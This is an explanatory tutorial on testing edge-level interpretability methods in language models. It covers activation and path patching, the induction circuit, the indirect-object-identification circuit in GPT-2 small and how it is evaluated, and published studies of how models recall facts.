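# Testing edge-level interpretability methods on distributed circuits in language models

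## Circuits, edges and induction heads

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network produces its outputs by examining its internal numbers. In much of the work on language models, researchers pick one behaviour the model shows reliably, such as finishing a repeated phrase, and look for the *circuit* behind it, a subgraph of the model's computation that they claim produces that behaviour. The *nodes* of the graph are components of the model, and an *edge* is the direct path from one node's output to another node's input. An *edge-level method* identifies the edges that belong to a circuit as well as the nodes.

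Edge-level methods are easiest to demonstrate on induction heads, components that copy repeated text. The harder targets are indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and factual recall, which means completing a prompt such as "The capital of France is" from knowledge stored in the model's weights. By the end, a reader should be able to test an edge-level method on a harder circuit or judge someone else's test.

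### The residual stream and the graph

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, or *logit*, for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding. Each position then has its own running vector, which the layers change only by adding to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream*. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Every component reads the stream through a linear map and adds the result of its computation back. A last linear map, the unembedding, turns the final vector into logits.

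Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so whatever a head in layer 2 wrote is still part of the sum in layer 9, unless a component in between has cancelled it. A head in layer 9 can read it directly. Every earlier component is therefore a possible input to every later one, and the graph has edges between distant layers as well as adjacent ones. However, layer normalisation rescales the stream before each component reads it, so the size at which one contribution arrives depends a little on all the others.

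GPT-2 small, the model that circuit studies use most often, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads and, by the count in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), 32,491 edges. This count treats the embedding and the logits as one node each and gives every head three separate inputs (its query, key and value, explained below). A head in layer $l$, counting from zero, then receives $3 \times (1 + 13l)$ edges, because each earlier layer holds 12 heads and an MLP. That comes to 31,320 edges into heads, plus 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the logits. With one input per head, the total would be 11,611. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts 32,923 edges in the same model. The difference of 432 is exactly three per head, so this count may also include the links inside each head. Percentages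 of edges are therefore comparable between papers only if the papers count edges the same way.

### Inside an attention head

At each position a head computes two things: how much weight to put on each position up to and including the current one, and what to carry over from there. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

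$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ gives a score for that pair. A softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, and researchers say that the head "attends to" the positions with large weights. The head's output at position $i$, which goes back into the stream, is

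$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j.$$

An earlier head can affect a later one through the later head's query, key or value. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Output that enters the query changes what the current position matches, and output that enters the key changes which queries an earlier position will match. Both change where the later head attends. Output that enters the value changes what the later head carries over, but not its attention weights. A graph that splits each head's input into these three can tell the cases apart, and the distinction matters a great deal for induction.

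### Patching a component, then a connection

*Activation patching* is the standard test of whether a component matters. It needs a *clean prompt*, which elicits the behaviour, and a *corrupted prompt*, which matches the clean one but lacks the information that decides the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the pair "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The test takes three forward passes, that is, three runs of the model, as *PatchLens* (2026) sets out for a similar pair of landmarks:

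1. Run the corrupted prompt and store the activations, meaning the intermediate values.
2. Run the clean prompt and note the output.
3. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite one component's output with its stored corrupted value, and let everything after it recompute.

If "Rome" now becomes less likely relative to "Paris", the component carried information about which landmark the prompt named. If their relative likelihood doesn't change, either the component plays no part or another component compensated for it. The test only reveals components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts are English sentences about where a building stands, so the test will miss a component that detects English or a question of location.

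One can also patch a clean value into the corrupted run. This tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer, whereas patching a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the answer depends on the component. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Overwriting a component with a corrupted value is one form of *ablation*. The common alternatives are to overwrite it with zeros or averages.

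To measure the change, most studies of this kind use the *logit difference*, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the main wrong one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on IOI sentences, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The measure suits a model whose components add their outputs together, because each output adds a roughly fixed amount to the difference. Probabilities are less suitable, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Taking a difference also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally. However, when the starting point is a corrupted run that favours the wrong answer, a patch that simply damages the model can increase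 the difference and look like a recovery.

Patching a whole component has a more basic limit. The component's output goes into the residual stream, where every later component can read it, so the patch changes all of its outgoing edges at once. Suppose that component A and a later component B both affect the model's output. A might act only through B, or it might act on the output directly while B also reads A and strengthens or weakens A's signal. Component patching can't distinguish between these two cases.

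*Path patching*, introduced by Wang and colleagues, separates them by changing one connection. They choose a sending head and a receiving input, such as the query of a later head. They run the clean and corrupted prompts and store the activations. In a third run, on the clean prompt, they give the sender its corrupted value, freeze all other heads at their clean values, and record the resulting value at the receiver. In a fourth run, also on the clean prompt, they set only the receiver to that recorded value and let everything downstream recompute. The drop in logit difference measures the connection's effect.

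Their version recomputes the MLP layers between sender and receiver, so a route that passes through an MLP still counts as direct. An edge in the graph of Hanna and colleagues is stricter, because there the MLP layers are nodes of their own. Patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ means changing one term in the sum that $v$ reads:

$$x_v \;\rightarrow\; x_v - z_u + z'_u,$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt. The same idea defines a run of a whole circuit. Set $i_{uv}$ to 1 for every edge inside the circuit and to 0 for every edge outside it, and give each node the input

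$$x_v = \sum_u \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right].$$

With every edge set to one, the model runs as usual on the clean prompt, and with every edge set to zero, it runs as it would on the corrupted prompt. Proposing a circuit means claiming that the behaviour survives when only a small set of edges is set to one.

A small set of edges can be enough, even though every node has many, because an edge only marks a possible influence. A head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small has 261 outgoing edges, by the count above. But Elhage and colleagues note that a head typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream has hundreds or thousands, so one head can easily write in directions that hardly overlap with those another head reads. The graph still includes an edge between two such heads, but that edge carries almost no signal.

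Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head and one neuron. The head, in the first layer, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". The neuron, in the next layer, responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". Corrupting the head removes the answer, so the head matters. Yet only three connections have to stay clean: from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron. The head's other outgoing edges can all take corrupted values without affecting the answer. A node-level method would correctly identify the head and the neuron, but not how they connect.

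### The induction circuit

The simplest real circuit of this kind completes a pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B]. In an example from Conmy and colleagues, "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the next token should be "ley", so [A] is "Durs" and [B] is "ley". Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found the circuit in small transformers with two layers and no MLPs, and worked out its mechanism from the weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), also at Anthropic, then looked for the same heads in models of many sizes.

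The circuit needs two heads in different layers. The first, a *previous-token head*, attends one token back at every position and writes that token's identity to the stream. At "ley", it writes that the previous token was "Durs". The second, an *induction head* in a later layer, computes its query from the current token and its keys from the information the first head wrote. At the second "Durs", the query therefore matches the key at "ley", and the head attends there. Its value carries the identity of the attended token, so its output raises the logit of "ley".

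In a graph with split inputs, the minimal version has seven edges:

| From | To | What the edge carries |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Previous-token head, query and key (two edges) | Position, so that the head attends one token back |
| Embedding | Previous-token head, value | Identity of the preceding token |
| Previous-token head | Induction head, key | The mark |
| Embedding | Induction head, query | The current token |
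| Embedding | Induction head, value | The token to copy |
| Induction head | Logits | A higher score for that token |

The previous-token head and the induction head form a circuit because the first head's output feeds into the second head's key. A key built only from the token at its own position can't match on the token before it, so an earlier head must first move that information forward. This is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. Wang and colleagues found evidence for the same edge in a larger model, GPT-2 small. When they patched the connections into its induction heads on IOI sentences, two heads stood out for their effect through the keys, one in layer 2 and one in layer 4, and both attend mainly to the previous token. They also patched the connections into the queries, because Olsson and colleagues had described a variant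 of the mechanism that works through queries, but found no significant effect.

People who build edge-level methods start with induction because the expected circuit is short and a known mechanism explains every edge in it. Test prompts are easy to generate, since the rule holds whatever A and B are. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where it must attend to the token that followed the current token last time and raise that token's logit. Random tokens also rule out help from memorised facts or grammar. Corrupted prompts are just as easy to make, because replacing the first A with another token removes the match and leaves B where it was. The model can also be small enough to test exhaustively. A two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLPs has 257 edges, compared with 32,491 in GPT-2 small by the same count,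 so one can patch every edge in turn and compare a faster method's scores with the exact ones.

The minimal account is incomplete even in a two-layer model. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended path patching to any set of complete routes from input to output, and used it to test the minimal account on ordinary web text instead of random tokens. The test kept the original input on the routes in the minimal account and gave every other route through the model's two induction heads values from unrelated text. It then compared the loss (the model's prediction error) token by token with the original model's. The minimal account scored 28.2%, on a scale where 0% means doing no better than if the induction heads did not matter and 100% means matching the original loss on every example.

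Adding routes back then raised the score in three steps. Some first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and output a transformed copy of it, and including the routes from those copies to the induction heads raised the score to 48.6%. Allowing matches on the last three tokens, not just one, raised it to 55.2%. One of the two heads also seemed to increase the odds of tokens that had already appeared, whether or not the preceding token matched, and including the routes for this effect raised the score to 73.5%.

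The choice of text matters when induction is used as a test. On repeated random tokens, the seven edges are a reasonable first answer key. On ordinary text, a method that returns more edges may be reporting connections the model uses, and counting all the extras as false positives would then penalise correct results. Trained models also tend to develop several induction heads, fed by more than one previous-token head. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in a small transformer trained on synthetic data.

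## The published circuit for indirect object identification

After induction, edge-level methods are usually tested on the circuit for indirect object identification that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call it the most studied circuit in any language model. The circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven classes. One class lowers the score of the right answer, and another has most of its effect only after other heads are removed.

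### The sentences and the three-name baseline

An IOI sentence introduces two people and then names one of them again. Wang and colleagues call the repeated name the subject (S) and the other name the indirect object (IO). In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object. S1 and S2 are the positions of the first and second "John", and END is the position of the final "to".

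They generated their sentences from 15 templates, with names from a list of 100 and places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Most templates describe a gift, though two end in "said to". Each template comes in both name orders, so the model can't succeed by always choosing the first name or the second. Every name, place and object is a single token, which keeps positions aligned between sentences. On 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to tokens other than the names in the sentence.

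Wang and colleagues removed the information that decides the answer by filling the same templates with three unrelated random names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name repeats and no single answer is right. Path patching takes its corrupted activations from one such sentence. A knockout, the paper's word for an ablation, replaces a head's output with its average over many of them. They computed the averages separately for each template because averaging across templates would mix values at verbs with values at names.

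Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would have removed too little information. The identity of the repeated name varies between sentences and would average out, but every sentence repeats some name, so the fact of repetition would survive. The team made this mistake in an early version of the work, and knocking out the heads that detect the repetition then seemed to have little effect. The three-name average still preserves the information that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, but not why it predicts a name at all.

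### One prompt through the circuit

The table lists all 26 heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Mark "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Attend to "went" |
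| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Mostly copy names, with more effect once the name movers are gone |

The model first has to detect that "John" has occurred before, which it does in two ways. Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend directly to the first. The model also uses the induction circuit described earlier, in which heads 2.2 and 4.11 mark "went" as following "John", and the induction heads attend there from the second "John". The induction heads would usually predict "went" again, but here later heads use their output as a signal that "John" is repeated and of where it first appeared.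 Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce that signal.

The S-inhibition heads bring the signal to the end of the sentence. From the final "to", they attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and their output enters the queries of the name movers. As a result, the name movers put less weight on "John" and more on "Mary", which receives an average weight of 0.59. They copy whatever they attend to, which raises the logit of "Mary".

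What the S-inhibition heads pass on has two parts. The *token signal* identifies the repeated name, and the *position signal* identifies where its first occurrence was. Wang and colleagues separated them by overwriting the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the first two names, for example, keeps John as the repeated name but inverts the position signal. This took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Inverting only the token signal took it to 1.77, and inverting both took it to −3.16. A simple sum fits the six combinations they tried, with an average error of 7% of the baseline:

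$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as identity. This has a practical consequence for anyone choosing corrupted prompts. A prompt that replaces both names but keeps the pattern of repetition leaves the stronger signal intact, so patching with it would understate much of the circuit.

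### Working back from the output

Wang and colleagues found these heads in roughly the reverse order. They began by path patching the direct connection from each head to the logits at the final position. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested whether the three name mover heads copy names by passing the residual stream at a name through each head's value and output matrices and then the unembedding, and checking whether that name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time for each name mover, and less than 20% of the time for an average head. With the sign of the output reversed, the negative name movers scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

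To find what determines the name movers' attention, Wang and colleagues patched only the paths into these heads' queries. They reasoned that the values already appeared to copy the input, and that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much information about the task. Four heads stood out, and patching all four at once moved attention from "Mary" to the first "John". Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads.

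Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values then identified four more heads that act at the second "John". Based on their attention patterns, 0.1 and 3.0 were classified as duplicate-token heads and 5.5 and 6.9 as induction heads, and all four showed the corresponding behavior on random tokens. Patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' keys added 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which have more diffuse attention and which the paper calls "fuzzy". A final round of patching, into the induction heads' keys, identified the two previous-token heads.

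Because most classes contained several similar heads, Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether they had missed any name movers. They expected the behaviour to fail when they knocked out all three known name movers together, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching with those heads knocked out, other heads had taken over much of the effect. They kept the eight strongest that belonged to no other class and called them backup name movers. They said the cut-off, an effect of 2%, was arbitrary, though the exact choice made little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

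### Why some heads oppose the answer

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative name movers hedge against confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives a more specific account, based on a study of head 10.7 on ordinary web text. If earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, head 10.7 attends to that appearance and lowers the token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour repeating "love", and suppressing it raises the probability of "war".

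They tested this account with an ablation that kept only the part of the head's output that pushes down the attended token, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output distribution, where removing its direct effect altogether would preserve 0%. The head's behaviour on IOI, which had looked specific to that task, is thus mostly general. On IOI sentences, the name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so head 10.7 suppresses it.

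This also explains part of the recovery after a knockout. Without the name movers, the negative heads have a weaker prediction to suppress, so they reduce the logit difference by less. McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers and measured how much each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation. Backup heads instead attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so when the name movers are removed, they attend to the name more and copy it themselves. Similar compensation occurs in other models, and it complicates any score based on ablation.

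An edge-level method should include the connections from name movers to negative heads in the circuit, even though they harm the answer. A method that keeps only connections with a positive effect will leave them out and may still score well on the logit difference.

The backup class is a looser grouping. In Wang and colleagues' appendix, four of the eight heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers. Two (10.2 and 11.9) attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 favours the subject and copies it, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) excludes them from an experiment on those two name movers because a change to the pair can't reach them. The third name mover, 10.0, is a layer later, so neither 9.0 nor 9.7 can respond to the knockout that gave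 the class its name. Both contribute a little with or without the knockout, and strictly speaking they are not backup components.

Further training can also move a head from one class to another. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences for three epochs, and its average logit difference rose to 11.56. The original heads, including the negative name movers, did the same jobs more strongly. Head 10.10, formerly a backup, began to behave as a name mover, and its direct contribution grew from 0.4 to 1.8. The classes survived fine-tuning, which suggests they describe something real about the model, but the difference between name movers and backups seems to be one of degree.

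### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit and applied them to their own circuit. Below, $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ is the full model and $C$ is the circuit. To run the circuit, they replaced every head outside it with that head's three-name average. The circuit keeps each head only at the position where it is active, so it uses 1.1% of all pairs of head and position.

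*Faithfulness* compares $F(C)$ with $F(M)$. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Faithfulness is a weak test by itself, because the paper's baseline, a smaller circuit of 13 heads without the negative, backup or fuzzy heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. The smaller circuit would be preferable on faithfulness alone, even though it leaves out two heads with some of the largest direct effects on the output.

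*Completeness* is meant to catch such omissions. If a model has two parallel mechanisms and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them will be perfectly faithful, but it will fail when that one is removed and the full model will not. The test therefore removes the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the model, and asks that

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

stay small for every $K$ inside the circuit. There are $2^{26}$ such sets, about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues sampled. With random sets and with whole classes, the 26-head circuit did well and the 13-head one clearly did not. They then searched greedily, adding one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The search found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One of the sets it turned up consisted of heads 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9. These sets mix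 several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain what the circuit was missing. On this hardest test, the full circuit did no better than the small one.

*Minimality* asks whether every head $v$ is needed. The test looks for some set $K$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. All 26 heads passed, each with a change of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. Some barely did. For 9.0 and 11.9, after removal of the other name movers and the negative heads, the change was from 0.45 to 0.41. The criterion is also lenient, because one favourable $K$ is enough and the direction of the change doesn't matter. The set chosen for head 9.6 consists of the other two name movers, and with those gone, removing 9.6 *raises* the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. That is enough to show that the head does something, but it says little about whether the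 circuit needs it to get the answer right.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, later put the circuit through three stricter statistical tests:

- The circuit and the model should outscore each other about equally often on individual prompts.
- Once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
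- Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from an irrelevant path added to it.

The IOI circuit failed all three tests, whereas an induction circuit passed the second and third. The comparison somewhat favors the induction circuit, which is small and comes from a toy transformer. Shi and colleagues could also delete about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges with little loss of faithfulness. Still, the IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

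### Prompts that repeat both names

If GPT-2 small solves IOI by avoiding the repeated name, then repeating the other name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something away. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences, and the average logit difference dropped to 1.23. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

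The attack supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repetition, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of it without knowing the circuit. It also raises a problem for the simple algorithm, because the model is still right more than three times out of four when both names are repeated and there is no unrepeated name to output.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) follows this up with two variants, DoubleIO and TripleIO, in which the indirect object appears two or three times. If the circuit followed the published algorithm, it would fail on both. Instead, its logit difference stayed high while the full model's fell, so the circuit considerably outperformed the model it is meant to explain. Most of the circuit's heads behaved almost exactly as they do on ordinary IOI sentences.

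The study calls the cause "S2 Hacking", and it results from how the knockout works. The circuit keeps its duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second mention of the subject, "John". At the second "Mary", the knockout sets those heads to their average values, so the circuit carries no signal that "Mary" is repeated too. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive a signal only about "John", whereas in the full model they receive signals about both names.

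A high score on new prompts can therefore be a warning sign, and testers should always compare it with the full model's score on the same prompts. The circuits the study found for the variants themselves contain all 26 original heads and at most 20 additional edges. Comparing nodes would show no difference between these circuits and the original, so the variants are a useful test of whether an edge-level method detects anything a node-level method misses.

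### Using the circuit as an answer key

Many evaluations use this circuit as the reference and count how many of its edges a new method recovers. Conmy and colleagues wrote the circuit out as a list of 1,041 edges for this purpose. The original work supports some parts of this list much better than others.

The largest gap is the MLP layers, all of which Wang and colleagues left running without analysing what they contribute. Knocking out the first one alone reverses the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any other one has little effect, but knocking out all eleven after the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the model prefers the wrong name. Together, the later MLPs must do something essential. A tester therefore can't use the original analysis to judge whether a method is right to return edges through particular MLPs.

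A second gap is that Wang and colleagues could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", which they must do for the rest of the circuit to work. Using path patching, they found no head with a significant effect through the S-inhibition heads' queries, and only modest effects through their keys. They came to think that many components each contribute a little to this attention pattern. This is the most distributed part of the behaviour, so it would be the most useful place to test an edge-level method, but it is also where the published circuit provides the least to check its results against.

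The circuit is also an average over templates. Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small uses slightly different circuits for different templates. They also noted that the logit difference varied between sentences with a standard deviation of about 40%, which they could not explain well. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's faithfulness also varied widely between individual prompts. They retested the circuit by ablating edges instead of whole heads, which better matches how Wang and colleagues describe it. When each head was restricted to its proper position, the median faithfulness score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. This suggests that some of the omitted edges weaken that preference.

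In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found some of what the published circuit is missing by examining the model's errors. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of their 100,000 test sentences. Under mean ablation, the published circuit scored 0.956 on their normalised faithfulness scale, where 1 matches the full model, but it reproduced only 15.2% of those errors and chose the right name in the rest. The researchers then searched for omitted heads to restore. On a fresh set of 26,000 sentences, adding 63 pairs of head and position raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the sentences the model gets right fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

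Part of the missing computation depends on the object in the sentence. Among 137 errors that the extended circuit newly reproduced, replacing the information from the object position with that for the word "snack" restored the right name in 107. Much of the object's influence passed through the S-inhibition heads. Another missing part involves the right name. Five first-layer heads and later MLPs change how the model represents that name at its own position, which alters the name movers' keys. Wang and colleagues had set these keys aside. Restoring the keys at that position was enough to reproduce 35 of the 137 errors. A method that returns edges for either mechanism would score lower against the published circuit, even though GPT-2 small uses both.

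In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that can transfer the answer from one prompt to another, and needed only three in GPT-2 small. The right number of heads depends on what the circuit has to do, so a mismatch with the published 26 is a reason to inspect each disputed edge before calling it an error.

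## Published analyses of factual recall

Researchers testing a method on IOI can compare its results with a published list of heads, even if that list is incomplete, but factual recall has no equivalent. Several groups have studied how models complete prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", but they used different models and units of analysis, and they disagree about which components hold the facts. The computation is also harder to trace because the model has to produce "Seattle" from its weights, whereas in IOI a head can copy the answer from the prompt.

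In this literature, a fact consists of a *subject* (the Space Needle), a *relation* (being located in a city) and an *attribute* (Seattle). "Subject" here means the entity the fact is about, not the repeated name in an IOI sentence.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the internal states that carry a fact in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with noise instead of using a second prompt:

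1. Run the prompt and store the residual stream at every position and layer.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one stored state at one position and layer, and let everything after it recompute.

The effect of a state is the probability of the right answer in the third run minus its probability in the second. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model's answer is mostly determined by then. The new finding was the effect at the subject's last token, so much earlier. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered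 up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

A state in the residual stream contains everything that earlier layers wrote, so restoring it doesn't show which layer supplied the fact. In the part of their study closest to a test of connections, Meng and colleagues restored the states again while holding the MLP layers at that position to their noisy values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. The lower states must therefore act through the MLP layers in the middle of the model.

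Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer takes in an encoding of the subject and adds properties it has memorised about that subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. If they are right, an edge-level method should find many MLP layers that each contribute a little. But they don't specify which layers contribute to any particular fact, so there is no list of edges to check a result against.

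### Enriching the subject and extracting the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how information travels through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it answers correctly. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they prevented the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions and measured how far the probability of "Apple" fell. They did this over nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. They call the blocked links "attention edges". Each one joins two token positions and covers every head in a layer, so it is not an edge between components.

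Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35–45%. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before the critical information about the subject does.

Geva and colleagues projected the hidden state at the subject's last token through the unembedding and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". They then measured the share of the 50 that occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, a process they call *subject enrichment*. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers at the subject's last token lowered the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention there lowered it by less than 30%. When the subject comes before the relation in the prompt,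 enrichment can't use the relation, because a position can't attend to later ones.

In the last step, the model picks one attribute out of the many. In 68.2% of prompts, the attention output at the last position had the model's final answer as its top token in at least one layer, compared with only 31.3% for MLP outputs. In the attention cases, the answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so the heads were selecting it and not just passing on a leading candidate. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, the weights of at least one head mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer, and such mappings were spread over 150 heads. The model therefore probably stores some facts in attention heads as well as in MLP layers.

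Later papers usually describe recall in three stages: early attention gathers the subject's tokens at its last position, MLP layers add information about the subject, and later attention extracts the answer. The gathering stage comes from other work, described below, while Geva and colleagues count the arrival of the relation as a separate step. The outline is well supported, but each stage spans many components. For the same model, Meng and colleagues emphasize the middle MLP layers, while Geva and colleagues emphasize the early ones.

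Factual recall may depend on different components in other model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that early MLP layers play a key role in GPT-type models, while models based on Alibaba's Qwen concentrate facts more in attention. Scoring a Qwen model against an answer key made for GPT-2 XL could therefore penalise a correct result.

### Looking up athletes' sports

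In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain at the level of neurons how a model recalls one narrow kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. They used Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, and 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Every prompt began with an example about golf to indicate that a sport should follow.

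The Google DeepMind team started from the output and patched in activations from prompts about athletes who play a different sport. Only a few nodes had much direct effect. The most important was head 16.20, which attends to the last token of the athlete's name and reads the sport from there. The five next most important heads also got much of their information from what 16.20 had written at that token. The researchers could therefore replace everything from layer 16 on with a fixed linear map that scores the three sports, built from the weights of head 16.20 and the unembedding. Accuracy fell from 100% to 98%.

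The beginning of the circuit was also simple. Attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the name's tokens at the position of the last one. For two-token names, this is close to adding one vector for the first name and another for the surname. Later attention hardly affects the lookup, so the researchers replaced its output from layer 2 onward with averages, which left a stack of MLP layers. With the text before the name also removed, a stack ending at layer 6 gave 85% accuracy and longer stacks reached 94%, compared with about 33% for guessing among three sports.

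The remaining step was the lookup itself, in MLP layers 2 to 6, which take in "Michael" and "Jordan" and produce a state from which "basketball" can be read. Nanda and colleagues could not trace this step to particular neurons or to any one layer. The five layers were also not doing the same job in parallel, since patching the connections between them disrupted the result. The researchers suspect that there is little more to find. An algorithmic task such as IOI has intermediate results, such as which name has occurred twice, but recalling a memorised fact need not have any, because nothing about the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball. They suggest treating the early MLP layers as a kind of embedding table for whole names, and studying the table's output instead of how it works.

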